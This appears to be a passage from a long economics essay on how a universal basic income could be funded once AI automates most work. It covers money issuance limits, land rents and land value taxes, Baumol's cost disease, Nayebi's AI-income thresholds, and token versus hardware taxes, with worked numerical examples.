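Other economists look at the state's future budgets. In *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (1981), Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace showed that a central bank may be unable to control inflation if the government keeps running deficits. The central bank can refuse to print money for a while, forcing the government to borrow. But the debt grows with interest, and if lenders eventually stop buying it, the central bank may have to print more than it would have at the start.

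Suppose a government pays a UBI but collects too little tax to cover it, and borrows the missing 2 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. If prices are steady, the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the debt reaches about 22 per cent of GDP. If lenders then won't let the debt grow faster than the economy, the government has to print about 2.4 per cent of GDP a year to cover the part of the gap and interest that it can't borrow. That is above the 2.1 per cent limit from the earlier issuance formula at this growth rate, even if the state creates all the new money. Printing 2 per cent a year from the start would have been within the limit.

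This result depends on the interest rate being higher than the economy's growth rate. If the economy grows faster than the interest rate, old debt shrinks relative to output even if nobody repays it. AI could therefore make deficits easier to sustain by raising growth, but it may also raise interest rates by making investment more profitable.

Economists including Christopher Sims and Michael Woodford later developed the fiscal theory of the price level. They compare the state's money and bonds to shares in a company, whose value depends on the profits that investors expect. The state's equivalent of profit is its surplus, the amount by which taxes exceed spending other than interest. In a simple form:

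money and government bonds outstanding / P = present value of expected real surpluses

"Real" means the surpluses are measured in goods, and "present value" means later surpluses count for less. If people hold 1,000 tickets and expect surpluses worth 1,000 baskets, a basket costs one ticket. If they start to expect only 500 baskets, the price doubles even though the state has issued no more tickets. This is close to what Grubb thinks happened to the Continental. The value of greenbacks also fluctuated with news from the battlefield. In July 1864, when the Union's prospects looked poor, a greenback dollar was worth less than 40 cents in gold, but it recovered much of its value by the end of the war.

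Critics reply that the equation may be a limit on government budgets rather than an explanation of prices. If a government raises taxes whenever its debt grows, the equation can hold at any price level. The theory is also hard to test because nobody can observe the surpluses people expect. Japan's government, for example, owes more than twice what the country produces in a year, yet Japan had decades of very low inflation. Supporters can say that people expected large surpluses eventually.

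The explanations lead to different forecasts if the state doubles the tickets today and promises to tax the extra ones away next year. A strict monetarist would expect the price of a basket to double now, while a supporter of the fiscal theory would expect it to change little, provided people trust the promise. Both would expect each ticket to buy less if the state doubled the tickets, supplied no more baskets and never took the extra tickets back.

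### When machine owners hold the money

Today a baker accepts dollars partly because employees will accept them as wages. The employees can then buy bread with the dollars, so the money keeps moving between people who each have something to sell. If machines do nearly all the work, most people will have little to sell to the machines' owners.

The babysitting co-op worked because everyone who earned scrip also needed a sitter. If a company with robot nannies had joined and taken every booking, it would soon have owned most of the scrip, but it would have had no children who needed a sitter. It would have had no reason to keep working unless the co-op let it spend the scrip on something else.

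The same could happen with a UBI. Suppose the state prints 100 dollars a week for former workers, who spend it on bread from the owners of the bread machines. An owner can spend the money on chips or a house from another owner, but owners as a group can only pass it around. After a year, they together have 5,200 dollars more than at the start. They may want to hold some of that as the economy grows, which is why the issuance formula leaves room for new money. They will try to spend the rest, which will push up prices.

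If the state instead taxes the owners 100 dollars a week, they have to sell bread to get the money. The state can then send the same 100 dollars back to the former workers, so the owners' holdings stop growing. If the tax is only 90 dollars, those holdings grow by 10 dollars a week.

Issuing money therefore doesn't replace taxation. The former workers can eat only if the owners give up bread, and in the long run the owners will do so only if they can use the dollars to pay taxes or buy something they want. The state could, for example, sell them leases on public land or licences to use radio frequencies, which would bring dollars back to the state as a tax does.

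A law forcing owners to accept the dollars wouldn't be enough, because they could still raise their prices. Grubb finds that legal tender laws didn't determine what paper money was worth in the colonies. If the state fixed the price of bread as well, the owners could bake less.

The state must also be able to collect the tax. Trammell and Ho discuss the argument that a UBI relies on companies continuing to obey the state when most people's labour is worth little. If the companies' owners could avoid the tax, they would have less reason to accept the state's money, and the UBI might lose its value even if the state kept paying it. Congress had a similar problem during the American Revolution, when it could print dollars but couldn't tax anybody.

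A country that rents AI from abroad has a harder time giving its currency value. The theoretical framework in the survey by Growiec and colleagues allows for some AI and capital income going to foreign owners. Those owners may owe no tax in the country, in which case they will want its currency only if they can use it to buy the country's exports or assets. If the country printed money to pay a UBI, its currency could fall and make the AI services it imports more expensive.

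### Paying people in computing power

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested universal basic compute, though he gave few details. Under the idea, "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", GPT-7 being a future OpenAI model. TechSpot reported that people could use their slice, sell it or donate it to cancer research.

A claim on compute is scrip that can be redeemed for one scarce good, computing power. It may solve the problem of the robot nannies, because the owners of machines need computing power to run them. A former worker could buy bread with a compute voucher, and the bakery's owner could use the voucher to run the bakery's machines.

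But people who need food and housing would sell most of their compute, so their income would depend on its market price. If each person received 100 hours of computing a month and an hour sold for two dollars, they could earn 200 dollars a month. If new data centres then cut the price to 20 cents, the same hours would sell for 20 dollars. Giving people a percentage of all compute, as Altman's word "slice" implies, would protect them better because they would get more hours as supply grew. Their income would still fall if the total value of compute fell.

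That total isn't yet large enough to fund a UBI. In mid-2026, the two leading AI companies were selling access worth a little over 100 billion dollars a year. Even if the state could give all of that access to the public, each American adult would receive only about 370 dollars' worth a year.

Compute also differs from the tins in the food baskets because nobody can store it, so any hour a data centre doesn't sell is lost. If people save their vouchers, chips may sit idle this month, and next month there may be too few for everyone who wants to redeem a voucher.

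The state must also obtain the compute. It can build data centres, buy computing time, or tax companies in computing time instead of dollars.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Larsen and colleagues would fund a Citizen's Dividend by auctioning permits. These permits are another kind of scrip, redeemable for the right to build a robot or an AI chip. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the dividend in this scenario starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035.

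*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives some of the plan's figures. Under the plan, the United States limits robots to 80 million in 2032, and a permit costs about $200,000 per robot. If the number of robots quadrupled to reach that limit, companies would need 60 million new permits, which would bring in $12 trillion. That would be enough to pay every adult about $45,000, before counting the permits for chips. Paying each adult a million dollars would cost about $270 trillion, almost nine times America's current GDP, so the later dividends depend on the plan's forecast of more than 80 per cent growth a year.

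Permits would also support the value of the dollar, because companies would need dollars to buy them. But, like the tickets, each permit would be worth less if the state issued more. If the state sold 120 million robot permits instead of 60 million and the price fell to 80,000 dollars, it would collect only 9.6 trillion dollars. A government that relied on permits to fund the dividend could therefore make more money by keeping robots scarce, even when extra robots would produce more of the goods people want to spend the dividend on.

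## Goods that stay scarce when machines make most things

Land in central London is scarce whatever a government does, unlike robot permits, which are scarce because a government limits them. Machines can't make more of that land, so if they make most other things cheap, the average price can stay level or fall while land gets much harder to afford.

Suppose households always spend 70 per cent of their money on machine-made goods and 30 per cent on renting land. At first they buy 70 goods and rent 30 plots, at a dollar each. Machines then make ten times as many goods, while the number of plots stays the same.

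| | At the start | Ten times the goods | After the state restores the price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $100 | $100 | $500 |
| Price of a good | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Rent of a plot | $1.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Price index | 100 | 20 | 100 |

With spending unchanged, the price of goods falls by 90 per cent and the price of land stays the same. The index measures how much money a household needs to live as well as before, allowing for it to buy more of whatever has become cheaper. The index falls to 0.1^0.7 × 1^0.3, or about 0.2, of its starting level, a drop of about 80 per cent. If the state issues money until the index is back at 100, spending rises to five times its starting level. Goods then cost half as much as they did at the start, and land costs five times as much.

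A renter who lives on a UBI of 10 dollars a year can afford seven goods and three plots at the start. If the state links the UBI to the price index, the payment stays at 10 dollars after the new money enters circulation. It then buys 14 goods, twice as many as before, but only three-fifths of a plot, a fifth of the original space. According to the index, the renter is exactly as well off as before. If the state instead linked the UBI to total spending, the payment would rise to 50 dollars, enough for 70 goods and the original three plots.

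An owner's rent from three plots rises from three dollars to 15, which buys 30 goods instead of three. Three dollars would have bought 30 goods even without the new money, because prices would have fallen by 90%. Owners with a mortgage gain more from the printing, because their rents rise fivefold while their debt stays the same.

The renter's position gets worse if people can't easily make do with less land and more goods. Suppose that when land becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to goods, people raise the ratio of goods to land they buy by only half a per cent. Then even if total spending stays at 100 dollars, the rent of a plot rises to 2.70 dollars, and landowners collect 81 of the 100 dollars. If the state restores the price index to its earlier level, a plot rents for 7.30 dollars and a good costs seven cents.

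Rents could also fall. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with automated goods, a fixed good such as land, and everything else. Automation raises the rent of the fixed good only if people spend less in total on automated goods. If those goods get 90 per cent cheaper and people buy five times as many, they spend half as much on them and can use part of the saving to outbid each other for land. If they buy 20 times as many, they spend twice as much and have less left for rent. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, but they might keep finding uses for cheap software or medicine.

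### Energy, minerals and machines

More output can make energy less scarce over time. Brown recalls Musk's 2017 claim that solar panels covering 100 miles by 100 miles could power the United States. That is about 0.3 per cent of the country's land, so there is room for the panels even if they need several times that area. Building the panels, batteries and power lines takes years, and Brown thinks politics and regulation slow this down most. Cheap energy would also ease water shortages, because desalination mainly needs power.

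The amount of copper or lithium in the ground is fixed, but robots could mine poorer ores and recover more metal from waste. A shortage of either metal could still limit production for a decade. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by Trammell and Patel that natural resources, including land, account for less than 5 per cent of all income, a share that has been fairly flat.

Chips and robots are scarce now, as the jump in chip prices during the 2026 investment boom showed, but factories can make more of them. Their scarcity matters here because it affects who earns the income while it lasts. Growiec and colleagues assume that production needs both machines that act and intelligence that directs them, and that neither is much use without the other. They compare three futures.

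If AI remains a tool that people must direct, human thinking is the scarce input and workers keep a large share of income. If AI takes over some essential tasks completely, people move into the remaining ones and can earn high wages because everything else depends on those tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links and does not expect large gains in growth until machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

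In the third future, AI can do everything, and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots and software that could run a million. Adding a robot would increase output but adding another copy of the software wouldn't, so customers' money goes to whoever owns robots. AI software companies might do very well for a while before this happens. Goods can keep getting cheaper throughout because people keep building robots, but people who own no robots get no share of the income from them.

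Even a fixed stock of chips may not earn high rents forever. In one of Song's simulations, each chip does more and more work while demand stays the same, and the rent on chips falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, the chips can do only a limited amount of work and people still want more, so the rent rises from 446 to 607. These economies are invented, but they show that chip owners' income depends on whether demand keeps exceeding what the chips can do, as well as on how many chips there are.

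### Services from people

Some services need as much human time as before, so they become more expensive as other industries become more productive. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). His best-known example is a string quartet, which needs four players for as long as it did in Beethoven's day. Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains that the quartet must still raise its players' pay as wages rise elsewhere, or its cellist will leave for a better-paid job.

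Helland and Tabarrok (2019) calculated the effect for Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which takes 2.66 hours of labour to perform. That labour was worth $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, so people had to give up 23 times as many other goods for a performance. They call this "not a disease but a blessing", because the quartet became more expensive only as people got better at making everything else. An average worker could still pay for a performance with 2.66 hours' wages. But someone whose income had only kept pace with consumer prices could afford one twenty-third as many performances as in 1826, and a UBI linked to those prices would leave its recipients in the same position.

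Hospitals and schools resemble the quartet, so governments may need some of the gains from AI to pay for them. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 per cent of tasks in private industry and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, but if public services keep up with demand, government deficits worsen by nearly 1 per cent of output. Rising relative costs account for less than a tenth of a percentage point of that increase. The rest comes mainly from income moving from wages to profits, which governments tax less.

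If governments froze public services at their present level, the deficit would improve by 1.5 per cent of output instead. They could expand services by 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit, but people would want 11.3 per cent. A government that hoped to pay for a UBI out of faster growth would therefore have to expand hospitals and schools by less than people want, or raise taxes.

Baumol's effect depends on workers having better-paid jobs to go to. If machines do nearly everything else, a cellist has no better-paid job to take, and former bakers will offer to cut hair or look after children for very little. Human services could therefore become more expensive while AI takes over some jobs, then cheaper once it has taken over most of them. When Bastani and colleagues assume that the stock of machines can't grow, wages fall even in their modest scenario.

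In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects people who have enough goods to spend more on services whose value lies partly in the person providing them, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality, and expects this demand to support jobs in those fields. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also cites an estimate that more than three-quarters of past shifts in spending between industries came from people getting richer, and about a quarter from changes in prices.

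Gijs, in *A serious consideration of what a post AGI economy and labor market might look like*, reports the objection that people have spent little of their extra income on watching performers. He replies that the category also includes chefs, tailors, drivers and personal assistants. A bigger difficulty is that Imas's evidence comes from people who had money to spend. If most workers lose their wages, only the machines' owners and people with a UBI can hire people for these services.

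Automation can make care and teaching less scarce for people who are happy to get them from a robot. It helps those who want a human only by giving other people more free time to provide care or teach.

### Goods valued for rank

People value some things partly because others can't have them. Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an item after learning that some others would be randomly excluded from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't paying to show off. In a later experiment, people bidding for art prints valued a human-made print 44 per cent more if it was the only copy, but an AI-made one only 21 per cent more, apparently because they felt a machine could always make another.

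Higher output cannot give everyone the best house in town. People can create new rankings, such as a championship in each chess club, but each ranking still has only one first place.

A UBI does little to help people get goods that stay scarce. Suppose two people want the same top-floor flat, and one can pay 1,000 dollars a month while the other can pay 600. The richer one gets it for just over 600. If both receive a UBI of 500 dollars a month and would spend all of it on the flat, they can bid up to 1,500 and 1,100. The richer one still gets the flat, now for just over 1,100, and the landlord gains 500 dollars a month.

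### Would landlords absorb a UBI?

Some critics expect a UBI of 500 dollars a month to raise every rent by 500 dollars. Their argument goes back to David Ricardo, who explained in 1817 why landowners gain from other people's progress. Suppose a year's work yields 100 loaves on a good farm, 80 on a middling one and 60 on poor land that anyone can use for free. Farmers will pay up to 40 loaves in rent for the good farm and 20 for the middling one, because that still leaves them with the 60 loaves they could earn on the free land.

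If better tools double every harvest, the rents double to 80 and 40 loaves, but each farmer keeps 120 loaves instead of 60. A landlord can charge only for what makes a place better than the next-best alternative, so he can't take everything the tenant has.

People would receive a UBI wherever they lived, so it wouldn't by itself make one place better than another. Suppose a job pays 500 dollars a month more in the city than in a small town, where a flat costs 300. Tenants will pay up to 800 for a similar flat in the city. If everyone then receives a UBI of 400 dollars, the city job still pays only 500 more, so city rents will rise only as far as people use the extra income to compete for the city's other attractions. If AI then eliminates the city jobs, people will have less reason to live there and can take their UBI to the town.

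Moving has drawbacks, especially for people with relatives to look after or children at school. Rents in the town may also rise until builders add enough homes to meet demand.

The effect on rents also depends on who pays for the UBI. In the economy with goods and land, landlords collect 30 cents of every extra dollar that people spend, so they would collect 30 per cent of a UBI paid for with printed money. If the state taxes some people to pay others, total spending doesn't change, but spending on rent can still rise. In the earlier bread economy, a tax moved 20 dollars from the richer inhabitant to the poorer one. If the poorer one would spend 40 per cent of that on rent and the richer one 20 per cent, landlords would collect an extra four dollars, a fifth of the transfer.

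Housing benefits offer some evidence. In the early 1990s France extended them to many low-income tenants who hadn't qualified before. The economist Gabrielle Fack compared their rents with those of slightly better-off tenants and estimated that each extra euro of benefit raised rents by 78 cents, mainly because the supply of housing hardly responded.

Essi Eerola and Teemu Lyytikäinen found no such effect in Finland. The housing allowance there changed abruptly at certain floor areas and construction years, so tenants of two nearly identical flats could receive different amounts. Landlords charged no more for the flats with the larger allowance. This comparison would miss an increase that affected all flats equally, so the allowance may still have raised rents overall.

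A UBI should raise rents by less than a housing benefit of the same size. Tenants who move in with their parents lose a housing benefit, but people on a UBI keep whatever they save on rent. The French result is still a warning for cities where little gets built. Robots could increase the supply of housing by building flats cheaply, and faster transport could bring more land within reach of a city. But planning laws must allow the construction, and the amount of land in city centres is fixed.

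### Taxing the land

Followers of the American writer Henry George would let rents rise and share them out. Dramé explains that George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), defended a citizen's dividend funded by the rise in land values from population growth and better technology. The usual way to collect that money is a land value tax, based on what a site would rent for without its buildings. An owner pays the same whether the site holds a tower or a car park, so the tax doesn't discourage building.

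Landlords can't easily pass this tax on. They already charge as much as tenants will pay, and they can't make land scarcer by producing less of it. They also can't move land abroad, as they could move money or chips.

In the economy with goods and land, a tax that took all land rent would raise 30 dollars of every 100 that people spend, or 81 dollars if people couldn't easily substitute goods for land. The tax therefore raises the most money when rent is hardest on renters. If the UBI pushed up rents, the state would collect the increase and pay it out again.

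At present the sums are much smaller. If natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, taxing away all of those earnings would raise under 5,750 dollars a year per American adult, or about 480 dollars a month. Officials would also have to separate the value of a property's site from that of the buildings and roads on it, which is often hard.

The tax would be hard on recent buyers. If a site earns 1,000 dollars a year and investors want a 5 per cent return, it sells for 20,000 dollars. An 80 per cent tax leaves the owner with 200 dollars a year, and the price drops to 4,000 dollars. Somebody who borrowed to buy the site would still owe the original loan. Taxing only future increases in value would avoid most of these losses, but the dividend would start very small.

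Sharing out land rents can increase inequality if the landowners have little else, such as pensioners in valuable houses. In one of Song's simulations, dividing the land equally halves inequality in access to it when rich people own most of it, but creates inequality where there was none when the people with the lowest incomes own the most. The first case is closer to reality because wealthy people usually own more land than poor people. A government might still let pensioners postpone the tax until they sell.

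### Who gets the penthouse?

Musk promised everyone a penthouse in reply to a user of X who had asked, "If money means nothing, what determines who gets the penthouse suite?" He also recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels, which describe a society without money, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*. Robots might well build everyone a luxurious flat with a roof terrace, but they can't fit everyone on the top floor of the same tower overlooking Central Park.

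Money helps determine which buyers get scarce goods, and it will still be needed for that once robots do the work. Lichtenberg reports that Musk has described wages as "a database for labor allocation", which explains why Musk thinks money will be pointless by then. Still, he seems to partly accept that scarce goods will need some form of money. He told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that energy would probably become "the de facto currency", according to a transcript titled *Elon Musk, a different conversation with Nikhil Kamath*. Kamath asked whether energy could store wealth if solar power made it free, and Musk agreed that it couldn't.

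Khosla replied to Musk that politics might not permit the abundance. He had warned in a 2024 essay that a small elite might thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. This political problem is separate from the scarcity of penthouses, which would remain even if politicians shared the machines' output perfectly, because no policy can give two families the same flat.

Without money, people would have to allocate such places in some other way. Earle, writing in The American Spectator, lists queues, quotas, administrative decisions and political bargaining among the alternatives. Each favours some people, such as those with time to queue or friends among the officials who decide.

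The state could instead give everyone the same number of points to spend on scarce places, and forbid people to sell them. Song finds that equal points work best if everyone wants the places equally. If one person loves the sea and another doesn't care about it, both would gain from a trade that the rules forbid. A market allows the trade but gives an advantage to people who inherited money. Which system works better therefore depends on how closely people's wealth matches how much they want the places.

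The charity Feeding America gives food banks across the United States a special currency to bid for donated food. *Cash Rules Everything Around Me*, a philosophical defence of housing markets, uses this system to show that prices can measure need and still produce fairly equal shares. A government could let people bid for homes in the same way, giving everyone an equal budget of tokens. The tokens would be a kind of scrip, so people would still be using money.

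## How much AI income a government would have to capture

Newly issued money can pay for only a small UBI unless output grows very quickly, so most of the funding would have to come from taxes or public ownership. Whether AI income could provide that funding depends on what the UBI costs, how much income AI generates and how much of that income the government can collect.

### Gross and net cost

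Paying every American adult 12,000 dollars a year would cost about 11 per cent of GDP gross. The net cost is lower because most people who receive the payment also pay some of the tax that funds it.

Suppose one person earns nothing, a second earns 30,000 dollars a year and a third earns 120,000 dollars a year. A 24 per cent tax on all their income would fund a UBI of 12,000 dollars a year for each of them.

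| Income | Tax | UBI | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $30,000 | $7,200 | $12,000 | +$4,800 |
| $120,000 | $28,800 | $12,000 | −$16,800 |

The state has to collect the full gross cost of 36,000 dollars, so that figure determines the tax rate. The net cost is only 16,800 dollars, which is the amount that moves from the top earner to other people.

Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach estimate that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would have a net cost of 2.67 per cent of GDP, according to *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. They assume payments of 16,000 dollars per adult and 8,000 per child, which have a gross cost of 4.86 trillion dollars, or nearly 17 per cent of GDP. A special tax takes half of a household's other income, including existing benefits, until the state has recovered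 the whole UBI. A single adult reaches that point at 32,000 dollars a year. This leaves a net cost of 784 billion dollars, and the estimate does not specify who would pay it. At 3 per cent growth, new money could cover between 0.5 and 2.1 per cent of GDP without raising prices.

The estimate also assumes that people go on earning as much as before. That is doubtful for some families, because the special tax comes on top of existing taxes. A couple with two children would lose about 70 cents of each extra dollar as they neared the point where they had paid back their UBI. Lowering that rate would raise the net cost. A larger payment would also raise it, to 6.6 per cent of GDP at 24,000 dollars per adult and 12,000 per child.

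Ending poverty this way would have cost over 9 per cent of GDP in 1967. That share has fallen mainly because the poverty line rises only with prices, while the economy has grown much faster. People living on such a UBI would therefore have fallen behind everyone else.

Automation could reverse the decline in net cost. Households that gain from the scheme would receive about 1.8 trillion dollars and pay back about 1 trillion from their other income. They couldn't pay that back if they lost their wages. If the middle earner in the three-person example loses their job to automation, and the 30,000 dollars go to the top earner as profit, the same tax still pays for the same UBI, but the net cost rises from 16,800 to 24,000 dollars. If a handful of people earned nearly everything, the net cost would be almost as high as the gross cost. The figure of 2.67 per cent is therefore a guide to the cost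 of introducing a UBI today, but 11 per cent is a better guide to the cost of paying 12,000 dollars per adult in an economy with little paid work.

### How much AI would have to earn

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, a paper revised in 2026, calculates how productive AI must become to fund a payment of 11 per cent of GDP. The model divides the economy into tasks that machines can do and tasks that only people can do. "Machines" here include software. The economy needs both kinds of task, as a hospital with faster scanners still needs nurses. As AI improves, the owners of machines receive a larger share of all income, and the state captures part of it. Rearranged slightly, Nayebi's formula for the threshold is:

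γ* = (1/α) × (b / (Θ(1 − c)))^σ × (Aκ)^(1 − σ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| γ* | How productive AI must be on automatable tasks, compared with earlier automation | The result |
| b | The payment as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public capture, the share of AI rents that reaches the state | 0.145 |
| c | The share of AI income that goes on running and compliance costs | 0.60 |
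| α | The share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily machine tasks and human tasks can replace each other (below 1, the economy needs both) | 0.66 |
| A | General productivity compared with 2017 | 1.07 |
| κ | The stock of capital, in years of output | 3.28 |

The 14.5 per cent rate of public capture is roughly the rate American companies actually pay in federal profits tax. The value of κ follows from assuming that the country invests 22 per cent of its output, that productivity grows by 1.1 per cent a year and that 5.6 per cent of capital wears out each year.

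If the state captured 14.5 per cent, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive on automatable tasks as earlier automation to pay for the basic income. If it captured 33 per cent, the threshold would be 3.2. The first figure comes from (0.11 / (0.145 × 0.40))^0.66 × (1.07 × 3.28)^0.34 / 0.42, and the second replaces 0.145 with 0.33.

The 1.90 in this calculation is the ratio of AI income to GDP needed to fund the payment. Out of every 100 dollars of AI income, 60 go on running costs, and the state captures 14.5 per cent of the other 40, or 5.80 dollars. To collect 11 dollars for every 100 dollars of GDP, it would need AI to earn 190 dollars for every 100 dollars that the whole economy earns, which is impossible. The next table lists the AI income needed for other payments and capture rates, including the net cost of ending poverty at today's wages.

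| Payment as a share of GDP | Public capture | Productivity threshold | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 11% | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 3.3 | 86% |
| 5% | 33% | 1.9 | 38% |
| 2.67% | 14.5% | 2.2 | 46% |
| 2.67% | 33% | 1.3 | 20% |

Nayebi describes the threshold of 5.6 as not obviously science-fictional. But with these running costs, no AI could fund the larger payment unless the state captured at least 27.5 per cent of its income. Even at 33 per cent, AI would have to earn 83 per cent of GDP. By comparison, all capital together, most of it unrelated to AI, earns less than half of the income that American businesses generate. Workers still receive about 54 per cent, according to official figures that Bayraktar cites.

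In Nayebi's equation for output, raising the productivity measure γ with the same machines and workers increases the owners' share of income but lowers total output. This means γ works more like a measure of how heavily the economy depends on machine tasks than of how well machines do them, so its thresholds are poorly suited to comparison with tests of AI's abilities. The AI income needed is a more useful result because it doesn't depend on γ.

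### Running costs and tax rates

The assumption that 60 per cent of AI income goes on costs comes from outside estimates of OpenAI's margins, and Nayebi treats it as highly uncertain. At today's level of capture, the threshold would be 4.8 if costs took 50 per cent and 7.6 if they took 75 per cent.

Deducting the full 60 per cent for costs may understate what the state can tax, because much of what an AI company spends on computing becomes taxable income for chipmakers and data-centre owners. Douglas made a similar mistake when he treated payments between firms as lost to the public. If the state could capture the same share of all those costs, the AI income needed for the 11 per cent payment would fall from 190 to 76 per cent of GDP at today's capture rate. At a 33 per cent capture rate, it would fall from 83 to 33 per cent of GDP.

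Nayebi also compares countries by putting their tax rates on company profits into the American calculation.

| Tax rate used | Productivity threshold | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 9% | 7.7 | 306% |
| Singapore, 17% | 5.0 | 162% |
| Sweden, 20.6% | 4.4 | 133% |
| Norway, 22% | 4.2 | 125% |
| Japan, 29.7% | 3.5 | 93% |

Only Japan's rate makes the payment possible. But official tax rates can overstate what a state collects, because companies claim deductions and move profits. They can also understate the public's share where the state owns assets. Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its invested reserves, and Abu Dhabi has large state investment funds.

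The model leaves out much that a government would need to know. It keeps the set of automatable tasks fixed and assumes that AI creates no new jobs, so it tests a bad case for workers. It doesn't predict when AI will reach a threshold, account for companies' efforts to avoid the tax, or estimate how much a higher rate would reduce their investment.

### Low prices or taxable profits

If AI makes everything cheap, as forecast, there may be less AI profit to tax. Suppose better machines cut the cost of baking a loaf from a dollar to 40 cents, and people keep buying 100 loaves a year. This saves 60 dollars a year, which customers, owners and the state can divide in different ways.

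| | Price of a loaf | Customers save | Owners keep | State collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries compete, no tax | $0.40 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| One company, 50% tax on profits | $1.00 | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| Bakeries compete, tax of 30 cents a loaf | $0.70 | $30 | $0 | $30 |

Companies that compete pass the productivity gain from AI on to customers through lower prices, while a monopoly keeps it as profit that the state can tax. Musk expects both falling prices and an enormous tax bill of his own. Both are possible if output grows so much that customers and owners each gain a lot, but a dollar passed on to customers can't also be taxed as profit.

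But the state can raise the money without a monopoly. A tax on each loaf brings in the same 30 dollars when bakeries compete, and the other 30 goes to customers instead of the owner. Low prices also make a UBI, like other aid, go further. Ten loaves cost a recipient 10 dollars under the monopoly and only 4 dollars under untaxed competition.

In the past, customers have received nearly all the gains from new technology. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that the extra profits American businesses made from innovation between 1948 and 2001 were about 2.2 per cent of the total gain, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. If AI followed that pattern, a gain of 1 trillion dollars a year would leave businesses with 22 billion dollars of extra profit. If the government captured a third of that, it could pay each American adult 27 dollars a year.

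That figure covers only profits above the ordinary return on investment. A tax on all capital income would also apply to the ordinary return on chips, robots and buildings. AI companies may keep more than past innovators did, because few firms supply the leading chips, cloud services and models.

Investors can badly overestimate how much of the gains from productivity companies will keep. According to the NBER, Nordhaus found that the rise in technology shares between 1995 and 2000 was roughly what would be justified if the companies could keep 90 per cent of the gains from much faster productivity growth. A public fund that bought AI shares at such prices would lose heavily if competition passed the gains to customers.

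Nayebi extends the model to markets with only a few suppliers. Extra profit, as a share of output, equals θ/ε, where θ is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares and ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when prices rise. θ is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four equal companies. If ε is 1, the four companies' extra profit is a quarter of output, and at 33 per cent capture the threshold for the 11 per cent payment falls from 3.2 to about 2.6. With ten equal companies, it falls only to 3.0.

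These figures exaggerate the benefit to the state, because the formula applies the extra profit to the whole of GDP. If the four companies made up a tenth of the economy, their extra profit would be 2.5 per cent of GDP instead of 25 per cent.

Nayebi warns against reading the result as a defence of monopoly. Dominant suppliers can shut out rivals, make it hard for customers to leave and make governments dependent on them. Nayebi advises a government that breaks up such companies to secure another public claim on the gains at the same time. The bread tax is a simple example.

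### Why token taxes fade

If software's share of income shrinks as Growiec and colleagues expect, the revenue from a token tax shrinks with it. In a simple version of their framework, once AI can do every essential task, output depends on hardware (K) and software (S):

output = 2KS / (K + S)

Suppose each earns what it adds to output. The table keeps the amount of hardware fixed while software multiplies.

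| Software per unit of hardware | Output | Software income | Hardware income | Revenue from a 20% token tax | Revenue from a 20% hardware tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $50 | $50 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $182 | $17 | $165 | $3.30 | $33.10 |
| 100 | $198 | $2 | $196 | $0.40 | $39.20 |

Software becomes a hundred times as plentiful, but output only doubles because the amount of hardware to run it on stays the same. Revenue from the token tax falls by 96 per cent, while revenue from the hardware tax almost quadruples. A permanent UBI that depended on the token tax would lose almost all its funding.

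Software's share also shrinks if the economy still needs people for some essential tasks, but the government can then collect part of what workers earn through an ordinary income tax. Once machines can do everything, it would have to rely mainly on capital taxes or public ownership.

Growiec and colleagues leave open the question of market power. A company with the only leading model could restrict access and keep its price high. The token tax would still raise money, but customers would pay more for AI.

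The effect of a tax on AI tokens also depends on who buys them. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) urge governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI capital that firms use to produce other things. A tax on a child's AI tutor works like any other consumption tax, but a tax on the AI that runs a bakery makes bread more expensive and gives the baker a reason to use less AI.

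### When a tax shrinks its own base

A tax on machines can also discourage people from building or using them. Bayraktar models a tax on automation in a scenario where automation greatly harms low-skilled workers. A tax of 0.10 per unit reduces automation by a quarter. Doubling the tax raises revenue by only 44 per cent, because firms automate still less. After collection costs, the money amounts to about 5 per cent of household consumption. At a tax of 0.589, firms stop automating and the tax raises nothing.

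Households in this model consume the most when the tax stops automation completely, because the scenario assumes that automation damages the economy. The tax deters automation well in this scenario, but it could never pay for a large UBI.

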